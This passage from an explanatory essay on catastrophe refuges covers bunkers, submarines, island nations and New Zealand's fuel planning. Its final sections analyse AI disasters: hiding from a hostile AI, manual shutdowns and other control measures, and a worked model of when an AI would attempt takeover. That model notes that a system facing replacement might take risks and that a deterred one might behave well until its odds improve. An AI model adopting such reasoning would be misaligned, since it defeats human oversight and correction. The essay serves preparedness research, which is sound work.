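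Finland comes closest to the Swiss level. In 2023 it had about 50,500 shelters with places for 4.8 million people, around 86 per cent of the population. Owners must be able to prepare them for use within 72 hours. Sweden has about 64,000 shelters for some 7 million people. Germany has public bunkers for about 480,000 people, less than 1 per cent of its population. In 2025 its civil protection agency proposed adapting tunnels, underground stations and car parks to shelter a million people. The same year Norway's government proposed requiring shelters in large new buildings again, a rule the country had dropped in 1998.

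Critics have long argued that shelter programmes could make leaders less afraid of war. But the shelters would protect against fallout if people reached them in time and the doors closed.

### Living without supplies

A refuge has to keep people alive for much longer, possibly without help. Baum and colleagues list the qualities it would need, and several of them conflict. Secrecy protects a refuge from desperate people outside, but its intended occupants also have to be able to get in. Permanent occupation ensures that someone is inside when a disaster strikes without warning, but then the refuge has to be pleasant enough to live in during ordinary times. The occupants also need a way to monitor the outside world so they know when to leave.

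Baum and colleagues recommend a refuge completely cut off from the surface. Such a refuge can't take in outside air, receive deliveries or send a broken pump away for repair.

**Air.** A nuclear submarine makes oxygen by passing electricity through water, but removing carbon dioxide is harder. Turchin and Green warn in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* that single-use chemicals would take up many tons of storage. A person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so a crew of 155 would need roughly 300 tonnes of lithium hydroxide, a common absorbent, to remove five years' worth. Submarines also have scrubbers that reuse their chemicals, but these need power and maintenance.

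**Water.** A submarine can desalinate seawater, and an underground refuge might use groundwater. Recycling waste water requires spare treatment capacity as well as tanks. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, considers a treatment plant that breaks down for ten days in every 35. It has to clean 35 days' waste water in 25 days, so it needs 1.4 times the normal capacity. With less, the backlog grows until any tank overflows.

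**Food.** Stored food is simple but bulky. Turchin and Green calculate what an American Ohio-class submarine could carry if supplies replaced its 24 missiles, which weigh 59 tons each. They allow 5 kilograms per person per day for food, medicine, clothing and spare parts:

*(24 × 59,000 kg) ÷ (155 people × 5 kg per day) = 1,827 days, or about five years*

This counts weight but not volume, and food takes up more room than a missile of the same weight. Growing plants for food would also freshen the air, but plants need light and space. Baum and colleagues favour making food chemically, which uses less energy, though people might not enjoy eating it.

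**Heat.** Nearly all the electricity used in a sealed refuge ends up as heat, and the occupants add about 100 watts each. Turyshev estimates that a settlement of 1,000 people on another world would use 11.8 megawatts on average, even if it imported its replacement equipment. An underground refuge for 150 people that used as much per person would have to get rid of about 1.8 megawatts of heat. To remove heat, Baum and colleagues suggest running pipes through the surrounding rock, or building beside flowing groundwater or in ice.

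In Turyshev's settlement, worn-out equipment alone requires about 1.5 tonnes of replacements per resident per year, which would be about 225 tonnes a year for 150 people. A simpler refuge on Earth would need much less, but its seals, bearings, filters and electronics would still wear out. Turchin and Green would take metal 3D printers, but Turyshev shows why these would not be enough. Unless the crew could recycle worn-out parts, making a kilogram of new ones would use slightly more than a kilogram of raw material, so the refuge would need a large store of metal. It would also need other machines to finish and test the parts.

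Navies choose submariners carefully and relieve them after a few months. After a catastrophe, nobody would relieve them, and most of their relatives might be dead. Turchin and Green regard people as one of the weakest parts of their plan for submarine refuges. They expect conflict in a confined group of young men and women, and think any other type of refuge would have the same problem.

### What closed habitats have shown

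The best-known test of self-sufficiency began in 1991, when eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona with its own farm, forest and miniature ocean. Microbes in the rich soil consumed oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. The concrete absorbed carbon dioxide that the plants could have turned back into oxygen. This absorption also hid the problem at first. Oxygen fell from 21 per cent of the air to about 14 over 16 months, and managers then pumped more in.

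The eight crew members of Biosphere 2 stayed inside for two years and grew about four-fifths of their food, but they lost weight and split into hostile factions. Their electricity came from outside. The complex covered 1.27 hectares, or about 1,600 square metres per person, so a refuge for 150 people with the same area per person would cover about 24 hectares.

Later experiments relied more on machines and did better. In 2017 and 2018, Chinese volunteers working in shifts of four kept a laboratory called Lunar Palace 1 occupied for 370 days while recycling about 98 per cent of the materials they used. They too depended on outside electricity and manufactured equipment.

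Turchin and Green put the longest known submarine stay underwater at about three months. British missile submarines have since made patrols of more than 200 days, so crews can endure longer isolation. But these submarines start with full stores and return to a dockyard for repairs.

Around 40 people spend each winter at the American South Pole station, with no scheduled flights for about eight months. In 1999 the station's only doctor found a lump in her breast and treated herself with drugs dropped by parachute until an aircraft could land. A refuge could stock more medicines, but a small crew would always be short of specialists.

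Astronauts have occupied the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, with regular deliveries from Earth. Trained people can therefore live in sealed spaces for months or years, but no sealed habitat has yet kept running without outside industry. A refuge stocked for two to five years is a much more credible aim than one that could operate indefinitely.

### Underground, underwater or behind filters

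Governments have deep bunkers, mostly for their own leaders, and private companies sell places in smaller ones. An underground refuge can hold more people and supplies than a submarine. But an enemy who knows where it is can target it, and survivors outside can besiege it. The United States stopped using a secret bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia after a journalist exposed it.

Deeper shelters are better protected but harder to cool, because rock warms by about 25 °C per kilometre of depth. Building in ice would solve the heat problem, but ice moves. At Camp Century, an American base of tunnels in the Greenland ice sheet, engineers cooled reactor equipment with a well melted in the ice. However, workers had to trim the tunnel walls and roofs almost constantly as the snow deformed, and the moving ice eventually ruined the base, as BLDGBLOG's *project iceworm* (2011) recounts.

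Submarines avoid several of these problems. Seawater cools the reactor and dilutes fallout, and the vessel can hide, move and survive under sea ice. Turchin and Green estimate the cost of different versions.

| Option | People | Time without surface support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra supplies and more women on military submarines | about 1,000 in all | 4 months | $1–100 million |
| One old submarine converted | 100–300 | 6 months | about $1 billion |
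| One purpose-built submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| A fleet of about ten | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |

The cheapest option is the most convincing, because the vessels and crews already exist. The $2 billion estimate is hard to believe, because Turchin and Green put the newest American missile submarine at $6 billion and their fleet averages $10 billion per vessel. Their converted submarine also lasts only six months in the table, although they calculate that it could carry five years of supplies.

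Turchin and Green think corrosion and marine growth would also limit a submarine to at most about five years without an overhaul in port. In the worst simulated nuclear winter, sunlight takes about ten years to return to normal, so the crew would have to come ashore while farming was still difficult. Turchin and Green give a submarine refuge only a 1 to 10 per cent chance of saving humanity, depending on the disaster. They expect submarines to be useless against a malicious superintelligence, but think one in a remote ocean might outlast an attack by robots infected with a computer virus, because the robots would run out of power.

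In a pandemic, a refuge could draw air from the surface if it filtered out the germs. Fans would push filtered air in and keep the pressure slightly higher than outside, so any leak would blow outwards. A standard high-efficiency filter lets through no more than 3 in 10,000 particles of the size hardest to catch. Two in a row would let through about one in 11 million, if the second worked as well as the first. Swiss shelters already use filtered air and raised pressure, though not for stays of years.

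Similar barriers keep laboratory mice free of germs for many generations, but the staff stay outside and pass in sterilised food. People entering a refuge could bring the disease with them, so everyone would need a long quarantine first. Occupants could also be trapped inside if the disease persisted in animals or soil. Such a building should be easier to construct than a submarine or a deep bunker, but without thick walls and large stores it would protect people from little except disease.

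No country or company is publicly known to have built a permanently occupied, self-sufficient refuge of any of these kinds.

### What a settlement in space would add

A settlement on the Moon or Mars would be out of reach of fallout, famine and most epidemics on Earth, but it would always need artificial air, pressure and radiation shielding. Turchin and Green guess that space refuges would initially cost more than a trillion dollars. They note that the International Space Station cost over $100 billion and can support six people for only three months.

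Turyshev asks what such a settlement would add to the protection people could get by spending the money on Earth. If the two options had the same side benefits, space would be the better choice only if:

*chance of the disaster × (p − q) > extra cost ÷ value of avoiding extinction*

Here *p* is the chance that humanity would survive the disaster through the settlement, and *q* is the share of the danger that prevention or protected sites on Earth would remove. Suppose the extra cost of the settlement is a thousandth of the value people place on avoiding extinction, and measures on Earth would remove half the danger. If the settlement had a 90 per cent chance of success, it would be worth building only if the chance of the disaster were above 0.25 per cent. If it had a 60 per cent chance of success, the chance of the disaster would have to be above 1 per cent. If the settlement worked no better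 than the measures on Earth, it would not be worth the extra cost, however likely the disaster.

Delay reduces the benefit further. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction on Earth over the next century, spread evenly, and a settlement needs 30 years to become independent. If it then had a 90 per cent chance of surviving alone, it would reduce the risk by 0.63 percentage points, instead of 0.9 if it were independent from the start. These figures are illustrative, and 30 years may be optimistic. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in low gravity, and Turyshev concludes that no one can yet put a date on an independent settlement.

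A space settlement that still imported medicines or computer chips would fail soon after the factories on Earth did. A war could also destroy the launch sites that supplied it. The case for space settlement is weak for nuclear winter in particular, because even a darkened Earth would have breathable air, normal gravity and plentiful water.

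## Islands and whole countries as refuges

A sealed refuge for 150 people could not make its own pumps, filters or medicines. A country that escaped the worst of a catastrophe would still have farms, hospitals, workshops and power stations, millions of people who knew how to run them, and a government to coordinate them. Most people could stay in their own homes. But modern countries depend on imports, so even a country that escaped both bombs and famine could decline once trade stopped.

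Small, remote islands have more in common with bunkers. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green describe an ideal island with 100 to 1,000 residents, fertile land, a harbour and a mountain about a kilometre high in case of tsunamis. Quarantine can work well in such places. American Samoa and New Caledonia had no deaths from the 1918 influenza. But a few hundred islanders would be as short of specialists as the crew of a sealed refuge, and war could still reach them despite their remoteness. During the Second World War, the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen, in the far south of the Indian Ocean, to check whether Germans were hiding there.

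### Why southern islands would cool less

Australia and New Zealand are thousands of kilometres from the most likely nuclear targets, so they might escape blast and most of the fallout. They would still lose sunlight as soot spread south, but the sea would slow the cooling. Water holds much more heat than dry soil, and as surface water cools, it sinks and warmer water replaces it. Wind off the ocean therefore keeps an island milder than the middle of a continent.

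In a study published in *Risk Analysis* in 2022, Boyd and Wilson looked for island nations that could survive a nuclear winter with their industry and institutions intact. They started with the food each country normally produces per person and subtracted the losses that Xia's team had calculated:

*food per person after the war = normal production per person × (1 − share lost)*

New Zealand normally produces 9,569 kilocalories per person per day. With 150 Tg of soot, it would lose about 58 per cent, leaving 4,000. Boyd and Wilson counted a country as able to feed itself if at least 2,200 remained. The table gives the preprint's figures in kilocalories per person per day. The journal version revised some numbers but kept the main conclusions.

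| Country | Normal | 5 Tg | 27 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 12,989 | 11,463 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 9,349 | 7,837 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 10,145 | 6,868 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,313 | 3,153 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 3,324 | 2,935 | 2,939 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 2,272 | 2,322 | 1,948 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 4,586 | 4,227 | 1,854 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 2,496 | 2,241 | 979 |

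Of 38 island nations, only the first five in the table could feed themselves at 150 Tg of soot. Australia could feed another 85 million people and New Zealand another 4 million. These results rely on the famine study and share its weaknesses, particularly its uncertain figures for Australian wheat.

Boyd and Wilson then ranked the eight countries on each of 13 measures, including food, energy, manufacturing, political stability, education, health security and military spending, and averaged the ranks. Australia came first with an average of 2.1, followed by New Zealand with 2.5, Iceland with 2.8 and Indonesia with 4.4. Their earlier study of pandemic refuges, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, had the same top three. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have plenty of food but little industry, so their people might survive but be unable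 to help rebuild an industrial world.

This average gives the share of people who use the internet as much weight as the food supply, so it can hide a fatal weakness. Australia scores very well on energy because it produces 320 per cent of what it uses, much of it as coal and gas. But its tractors need refined oil products, and Australia is a large net importer of those.

### New Zealand's food and fuel

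New Zealand's food exports alone contain 8,150 kilocalories a day for each resident, and would still contain about 3,400 in the worst nuclear winter. The milk powder the country now exports could then meet about 90 per cent of the population's needs. However, *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that current production of frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone, so farmers would have to plant more of them or keep the dairy industry going.

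Either would take diesel, and New Zealand has imported all its refined fuel since the Marsden Point refinery closed in April 2022. Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues, in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (2024), worked out the least diesel that could feed the country. Its 5.1 million people eat 16.2 trillion kilojoules a year. If they ate only wheat, they would need about 1,158,000 tonnes:

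*1,158,000 tonnes ÷ 9.9 tonnes per hectare × 43 litres of diesel per hectare = about 5.0 million litres a year*

Lorries making 20-kilometre round trips from farm to processing plant would bring the total to 5.4 million litres. Potatoes would take 12.3 million litres and milk 38.7 million. In the worst nuclear winter, yields would fall by 61 per cent, so farmers would have to work 2.6 times as much land, and the wheat would take 13.3 million litres.

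New Zealand used 3.7 billion litres of diesel in 2019, and producing the wheat would take less than 0.5 per cent of that, even in a nuclear winter. But other users could burn the fuel first. In 2022 the government announced plans to make fuel companies hold 21 days' supply of diesel, or 213 million litres. If the whole country cut its use by 90 per cent, that would last seven months. If only farms and food lorries used it, it would last until it spoiled, usually after 6 to 24 months.

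After that, farmers could run their machines on biodiesel made from canola. Boyd and colleagues estimate that wheat farming would need between 4,600 and 35,000 hectares of canola, depending on the climate and the distances involved. New Zealand grows about 700 hectares. An existing cooking-oil plant could press roughly enough seed, though turning the oil into biodiesel would need more equipment.

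These are minimum figures. They assume that farmers could quickly plant nearly three times as much wheat as they do now, or seven times as much in a nuclear winter, and they leave out the fuel needed to carry food from processing plants to shops.

Medicines and machine parts are harder to replace than diesel. Boyd and Wilson fear that failures could spread from one system to another. For example, a missing part could stop a cold store and spoil the food inside. They think New Zealand could fall back to a non-industrial economy with eighteenth-century farming. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom they quote, wrote in 2020 that it was hard to see why the country would not come through with most of its technology and institutions. Boyd and Wilson describe several ways it could lose them, but do not show that collapse is likely. They do argue convincingly that a food surplus alone would not keep an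 industrial society running.

New Zealand faced a mild version of the problem in 2026. American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February started a war that soon closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil trade passes. Within days, petrol reached NZ$3 a litre and some filling stations began to run dry (Boyd and Wilson, 2026, *From Technocracy to Democracy*). New Zealand's foreign ministry had warned in July 2025, in *NZ economy not immune to conflict in the Middle East*, that a wider conflict could disrupt the strait. Boyd and Wilson had estimated that after a catastrophic loss of imports, fuel stocks would last about 160 days if reserved for essential services.

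### Why no country is safe from everything

Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, looked beyond nuclear winter. They reviewed 152 documents on three classes of disaster:

- sudden loss of sunlight, from nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid
- infrastructure loss, for instance from a solar storm or cyberattacks
- widespread disease, whether natural, accidentally released or deliberately spread

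A hostile AI system could cause some of these disasters, but it is not a separate class. The team counted how often documents named a country as resilient, then added countries that seemed to have the right features. Only Australia, New Zealand and Japan were among the five most-mentioned countries in all three classes, and only Australia was named directly in each.

Australia grows a lot of food in varied climates, with a long growing season, and has coal, gas and forests. New Zealand is remote and democratic, makes its own nitrogen fertiliser, and has enough phosphorus in its soils for years or decades of farming. Japan has a large industrial base, good health care and relatively low inequality.

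All three have serious weaknesses. New Zealand has active volcanoes and little industry. Japan depends heavily on imports, and its cities are among the targets in the 150 Tg war that Xia's team modelled, so it would be a poor refuge in a nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues suggest Tasmania, a cool farming island off southern Australia, as a refuge within Australia if sunlight falls sharply, but it lies in one of the zones most exposed to solar storms. Iceland, third in Boyd and Wilson's ranking, is so far north that it would cool sharply.

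The number of mentions also reflects how much researchers have studied a country. A small group wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, and one member, Matt Boyd, co-wrote the review. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to Uruguay, which has many of the same strengths but has been studied little.

### What Covid-19 showed about islands

Covid-19 provided a real test of isolation. Jehn and colleagues report that islands had 64.8 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. The difference between strategies was larger. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than normal, while other places had 166.5 more.

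Being surrounded by sea probably helped islands, because longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths there but not elsewhere. But some islands also had few visitors and flights, which could explain part of the gap. The more democratic islands controlled their borders more effectively, perhaps because people trusted the rules. The success of China and Western Australia, which have land borders, suggests that organisation mattered as well as geography. Ships kept delivering fuel and medicine to islands that had closed their borders to travellers, so the islands' success is little guide to how they would manage without trade.

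The pandemic also exposed flaws in an earlier ranking, the Global Health Security Index, which was launched in 2019 and scores countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It placed the United States among the best prepared, but the country did poorly, which Jehn and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of political will and social cohesion. Islands did well despite generally lower scores. The index predicted deaths fairly well among countries that were not islands, but it gave too little weight to leadership. The index is also one of Boyd and Wilson's 13 measures. Experts misjudged countries' readiness for a pandemic, a kind of disaster with many precedents, so their rankings for nuclear winter deserve even less confidence.

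Researchers can study nuclear winter only through models and analogies. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* uses the aftermath of an Indonesian eruption as an analogy. That eruption cooled the world's land by about 1.9 °C the following year, but the worst simulated nuclear war cools the whole world by 9.5 °C.

### Trade-offs that governments can and cannot change

The same feature can protect a country from one disaster and expose it to another. The table lists some of the trade-offs that Jehn and colleagues identify.

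| Feature | How it helps | How it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Makes it easier to keep out disease | Puts fuel, parts and outside help further away when infrastructure fails |
| Large industrial base | Can switch to making new foods under a dark sky | Relies on digital systems and long supply chains |
| Modern, connected power grid | Lets neighbours share electricity | Can spread failures and is harder to run by hand |
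| High-yield farming | Produces a larger surplus | Needs fertiliser and pesticides |
| Alliance with a nuclear power | May deter an attack | Makes the country a likelier target |

After Russian cyberattacks disrupted the digital controls of Ukraine's grid, operators went back to running it by hand, which shows the value of older equipment. Cuba has coped with limited trade and shortages of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, so losing imports need not lead to collapse, though having no trade at all would be harder to survive.

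The last row of the table matters most for Australia, a close American ally. An enemy might attack military bases there or try to stop an undamaged Australia from helping the United States recover. Turchin and Green similarly warn that small islands need some defence against looters but could become targets if they turned into major military bases. Preparing a refuge with weapons or bases that an enemy feared could therefore make it less safe.

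Even outside the Southern Hemisphere, a government can store food and fuel, set up shortwave radio networks and design a power grid that splits into independent sections. Jehn and colleagues emphasize democracy, low inequality, low corruption and public trust, because these seem to help in all three classes of disaster without making any of them worse. Their evidence is mostly correlational and comes from Covid-19 and from societies that lived through a cold period in the sixth century. Stores and radios are a surer investment, because they would clearly be useful and officials can buy them within a few years.

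### What Australia and New Zealand have planned

New Zealand's National Risk Register lists 14 hazards and 11 security threats. The Ministry for the Environment's *Building New Zealand's long-term resilience to hazards* (2025), a summary of an official briefing, names six hazards as the most worrying: pandemics, earthquakes, volcanic activity, severe weather and flooding, tsunamis, and space weather. The full briefing says that an eruption like Tambora could cause crop failures and disrupt trade worldwide. But Boyd and Wilson's *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* (2026) found that the briefing mentions liquid fuel only in a phrase in an annex, and that the published register gives no likelihoods, detailed scenarios or options for reducing the risks.

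New Zealand's government has done more about fuel since the Hormuz crisis. In July 2026 it opened a diesel reserve in refurbished tanks at Marsden Point, and in October it extended the arrangement to August 2027. The reserve is about 90 million litres, or nine days' normal use, according to the government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026). That is nearly seven times the diesel needed to grow a year's wheat in the worst nuclear winter, so rationing rules could matter more than the size of the reserve. The National Fuel Plan of 2024 lists 14 groups of critical customers but does not rank them by priority or set quotas, according to the newsletter *every country in our supply chain*.

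New Zealand and Singapore have also agreed not to restrict exports to each other in a crisis (Dodd, 2026, *How should NZ boost its fuel security?*). The agreement would help if Singapore had fuel but was tempted to keep it, but not if its refineries ran out of crude oil.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) lists Australia's national Crisis Management Framework and its cyber response plan, in place since June 2025, among the country's emergency arrangements. The cyber plan is directly relevant to infrastructure loss. Australia is exposed to oil supply interruptions, and the University of Auckland's *Global oil chokepoint shows up fragile fuel security* (2026) describes the Hormuz closure as a shock to both Australia and New Zealand.

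Boyd and Wilson want New Zealand to build at least one biofuel refinery, appoint an independent parliamentary commissioner for catastrophic risk, and work more closely with Australia and Pacific neighbours on vaccine manufacturing and shipping. Cooperation with Australia could be especially valuable because Australian factories might supply some of the parts and medicines New Zealand cannot make, if the two countries had ships and fuel to carry them.

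## What preparation could do against a dangerous AI system

A grain surplus or a diesel reserve would help a country through any disaster that stopped trade, including one caused by AI. But AI could cause several very different disasters, and a measure that saved millions of people in one might not help in another.

### Matching preparations to AI disasters

The table covers six ways an AI disaster could unfold. "Hardened systems" are power, water and communication networks that are hard for intruders to disable and that people can run by hand.

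| Disaster | Food stores | Shelter | Isolation | Hardened systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that AI helped start | Essential | Protects against fallout | Distance from targets helps | Help survivors recover |
| AI-aided pandemic | Let people stay at home | Helps only with filtered air | The best protection | Keep services running while staff are ill |
| Failure of power and networks | Essential | Little use | Helps places that make their own food and power | The best protection |
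| Open conflict with an AI system | Useful while it lasts | Helps against some attacks | Buys time | Could decide who wins |
| Completed takeover | Useful only if the AI leaves people alone | The same | The same | Probably too late |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No use | No use | Might preserve some skills | Help if people can still run them without AI |

A pathogen designed with AI's help would still have to reach its victims, so closed borders and filtered air could keep it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by international experts, also lists early detection, quarantine and stockpiles of medicines. These measures would work less well if an AI system carried out the attack itself, because it could release a second pathogen once people had adapted to the first.

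If power and networks failed, stored food and water would buy time for repairs. The International AI Safety Report suggests isolating infected computers while backup equipment keeps essential services going, then rebuilding from offline copies. Engineers would have to restore several systems together. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

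In an open conflict, an AI system would need data centres, electricity, and either people or robots to maintain them. Stored food and shelter could keep people alive while they tried to cut off the AI's access to these. After a completed takeover, the AI would control the warehouses and the roads to them, so survival would depend mainly on its goals.

If people lost influence to AI gradually, there would be no obvious moment to open the food stores. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes people who depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills, or can no longer agree to switch it off. The useful preparation is to keep enough people in practice at running power stations, waterworks and food distribution without AI. A country that could manage without its AI systems for a month would also find it easier to refuse them more authority.

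### The argument that hiding would fail

The forum writer A. Nobody argues that even billionaires with bunkers could not survive an AI system trying to kill everyone. Money and distance protect people from most disasters by letting them wait out the danger, but an intelligent enemy could defeat that plan.

A dangerous AI system could search for people hiding in bunkers. Building a bunker leaves records of land purchases, deliveries and contractors, and satellites can detect its heat. People might also not reach their bunker in time, since the AI system would have no reason to warn them.

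An AI system that could not break into a bunker could also wait for the supplies to run out, because a bunker depends on stored food, spare parts and specialists from outside. Or the system could change the world outside so much that the occupants had nowhere to return to.

A. Nobody also argues that an AI system would have no reason to spare the last few thousand survivors, because their descendants might one day threaten it and even a risk of 0.000001 per cent (one in 100 million) would be worth removing. If the system stood to lose everything, removing that risk would be worth up to a hundred-millionth of everything it had or expected to gain. This could justify a very thorough search by a system that hoped to use the resources of other stars, but probably not by one that was short of electricity and fighting a rival.

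### Where hiding could still work

In A. Nobody's scenario, the AI system is almost all-powerful, has the goal of killing everyone and cannot be stopped. Hiding looks more useful if any of these assumptions is wrong.

**A weak system.** An AI system might be able to wreck power grids but have few robots, or depend on factories that only people could run. It could not search every valley, and its machines would wear out, so a remote farming community might outlast it. Even if the system copied itself across the internet, it would need electricity and working hardware, and people could still damage it until it could supply these without them. The online post *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* claims instead that people would threaten an AI system only during its first few seconds, before it had copied itself. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most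 mental tasks.)

**An indifferent system.** If the AI wanted only raw materials, the post recommends getting as far from it as possible. The ocean might be a low priority for mining, so a good boat could help, as could living somewhere without valuable ores. These steps might give people extra years, but one reader replied that pollution from the AI's industry, such as exhaust from millions of rocket launches, could kill them anyway. The objection is serious because Greenblatt estimated that most of the extinction risk after a takeover comes from industrial expansion.

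A. Nobody argues that an indifferent AI would spare no one, because it would still remove people as a possible threat. But a system that hunts down every possible threat is not indifferent, so the argument shows only that indifference might not last.

**A system with particular enemies.** An AI system might attack only people who could build a rival to it, in which case the post advises staying out of AI development. Or it might attack only the citizens of a country that its operators were fighting, in which case the post advises moving to a neutral country. Moving is sound advice for the same reason that distance from targets helps in a nuclear war. The argument for staying out of AI development compares people to ants that a god would not bother to kill. A reader replied that humans kill a lot of ants, and that people would survive only if they were useful to the AI or if killing them took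 more resources than they consumed.

Refuges have their best chance against an AI system that someone eventually stops, because they only have to stay hidden until then. Suppose the system has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding any particular refuge. That refuge has a 54 per cent chance of staying hidden for one year and a 29 per cent chance for two, but only a 0.2 per cent chance for ten. If there were 100 such refuges and the system found each one independently, about 29 would be left after two years. After ten years, the chance that any remained would be only about one in five.

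These numbers are invented, but they show why the length of the conflict matters. If soldiers, engineers or a rival AI system defeated the attacker within two years, hidden groups with food and tools could help rebuild. If nobody did, hiding would mostly postpone their deaths. Even if the attacker were defeated, survivors might come out to a society that no longer functioned. The post describes a scenario in which every computer processor on Earth is destroyed, without saying how, and advises people to prepare for a large-scale collapse.

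### Denying an AI system the means of harm

Planners can also try to reduce the chance that an AI disaster gets so bad that people need to hide. Gruetzemacher starts from the definition of loss of control, which covers cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. In the first kind of case, governments need plans for regaining control and recovering afterwards. No response plan can help in the second, so earlier work has to make regaining control possible, even if it would still be extremely costly.

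Gruetzemacher then distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, AI systems might interact too fast for people to intervene, as happens when automated trading makes share prices crash. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading during a crash, and similar cut-outs could work for AI. A system deliberately resisting people would adapt to whatever they did, so leaders would have to authorise increasingly severe measures and keep them in place until the danger was gone. These could go as far as shutting down power over a wide area.

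The framework includes two kinds of resilience. The first limits what an AI system could do in the physical world, however clever it was. For example, large power stations could keep a manual shutdown control that hackers cannot override. Robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their permission to operate. Governments could also monitor the equipment needed to make dangerous pathogens.

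Gruetzemacher argues that "we do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system" if protections rest on physical and mathematical limits. This is a good reason to prefer a manual switch to cleverer software. But someone has to guard the switch, and an AI system might deceive, bribe or threaten that person. Gruetzemacher accepts that persuasion would remain a danger, but hopes to force an AI system to rely on such uncertain methods.

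The protections would also have to be nearly complete. Experts would need to list every condition that must hold for people to be able to regain control, and keep the list up to date. Gruetzemacher does not know which organisation could manage this. Many of the measures would do little unless most countries adopted them. A government could still justify some of them without settling how dangerous AI is. Manual controls, for example, would also protect power stations from human hackers.

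### Surviving an emergency shutdown

The second kind of resilience would help society withstand the damage from its own response. Shutting down networks or electricity could stop an AI system, but it could also stop water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries. Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital systems could badly disrupt supply chains, and that losing power could endanger billions of people. Leaders who knew this might wait too long to act.

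If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, a shutdown is worth ordering only if:

*chance that the AI would cause the catastrophe × deaths the shutdown would prevent > deaths the shutdown would cause*

Suppose an AI system might kill 2 billion people, and a shutdown would certainly stop it but would kill 400 million. Leaders should order the shutdown only if they think the chance of the catastrophe is above 20 per cent. If food, water and medical stores cut the deaths from a shutdown to 20 million, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, so leaders could act on much weaker evidence.

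Leaders would also be wrong more often. If they ordered a shutdown whenever the chance was 1 per cent, 99 out of 100 shutdowns would be unnecessary, and each would kill 20 million people. Preparation makes a shutdown more usable, but leaders would still need good evidence. Gruetzemacher would require very high confidence before the most drastic shutdowns, but admits that leaders might not get it quickly. The framework does not cover how they would detect a dangerous system or confirm that it was out of control.

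A shutdown might have to last longer than a normal power cut, because the AI system could start again if engineers restored the networks while it was still present somewhere. A week's supplies at home would be enough for a brief interruption, but a shutdown lasting months would reduce harvests and rule out foods made in factories, as any long loss of power would.

Gruetzemacher names food, medicines and backup power as priorities, and notes that cold countries could be in particular danger if they lost natural gas in winter. Food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher finds that no state has acted on that research. It is unclear from public information whether American emergency plans could cope with a nationwide loss of infrastructure.

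Stored supplies and hand-operated pumps have the strongest case of any preparation for an AI disaster, because they would also help after a solar storm, a cyberattack or a nuclear war.

### Whether resilience would deter an AI system

Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience could discourage an AI system from attempting a takeover. The system would be less sure of success if people controlled the machinery it needed. A threat to shut down the power would also be more credible if people could survive the shutdown.

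This works only if the system weighs its chances and has something to lose. It would attempt a takeover if:

*chance of success × value of success + chance of failure × value of failure > value of staying under human control*

Suppose an AI system values escaping human control at 100, failing in the attempt at 0 and staying under control at 20. It would try to escape if its chance of success were above 20 per cent. If better preparation reduced that chance from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, it would stay under control.

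Now suppose the system expects engineers to replace it next month with a model that has different goals. Staying under control might then be worth only 1 to it, so even a 10 per cent chance of success would be worth taking. Gruetzemacher recognises that systems facing replacement might take large risks. Developers replace their models often, so this exception could cover many of the systems that people most want to deter.

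A deterred system might also wait. It could behave well while people gave it more responsibility, then act once its chances had improved. Preparation would still have given people more time, but they could find the problem only if they kept looking.

Deterrence would not prevent accidents, because an accident doesn't involve a decision to attack. There is also no direct evidence that deterrence would work on an AI system. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in suggests that its agents considered how society might retaliate.

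The most common objection to this planning is that a superintelligence would find a way around it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to win easily, and Gruetzemacher thinks this belief explains why so few people have studied how to respond. Food stores and manual switches probably would not stop a system that could persuade almost anyone, invent unforeseen technologies and run its own factories.

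But AI systems may cause serious harm long before they reach that level. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises the focus on hypothetical systems that no human safeguards could withstand. It points out that partial losses of control happen all the time in complex societies, and recommends building systems that can absorb them, reset and rebuild. That is sensible advice for dealing with an AI that can disable a power grid but cannot yet maintain its own data centres. Whether it is enough depends on how long AI remains at that stage, which nobody knows.

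### How ready governments are

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried to identify the capabilities a government would need in an AI crisis. They wrote scenarios about AI-aided biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. For each one, they asked which capabilities would be necessary and whether officials could provide them in time without preparing first.

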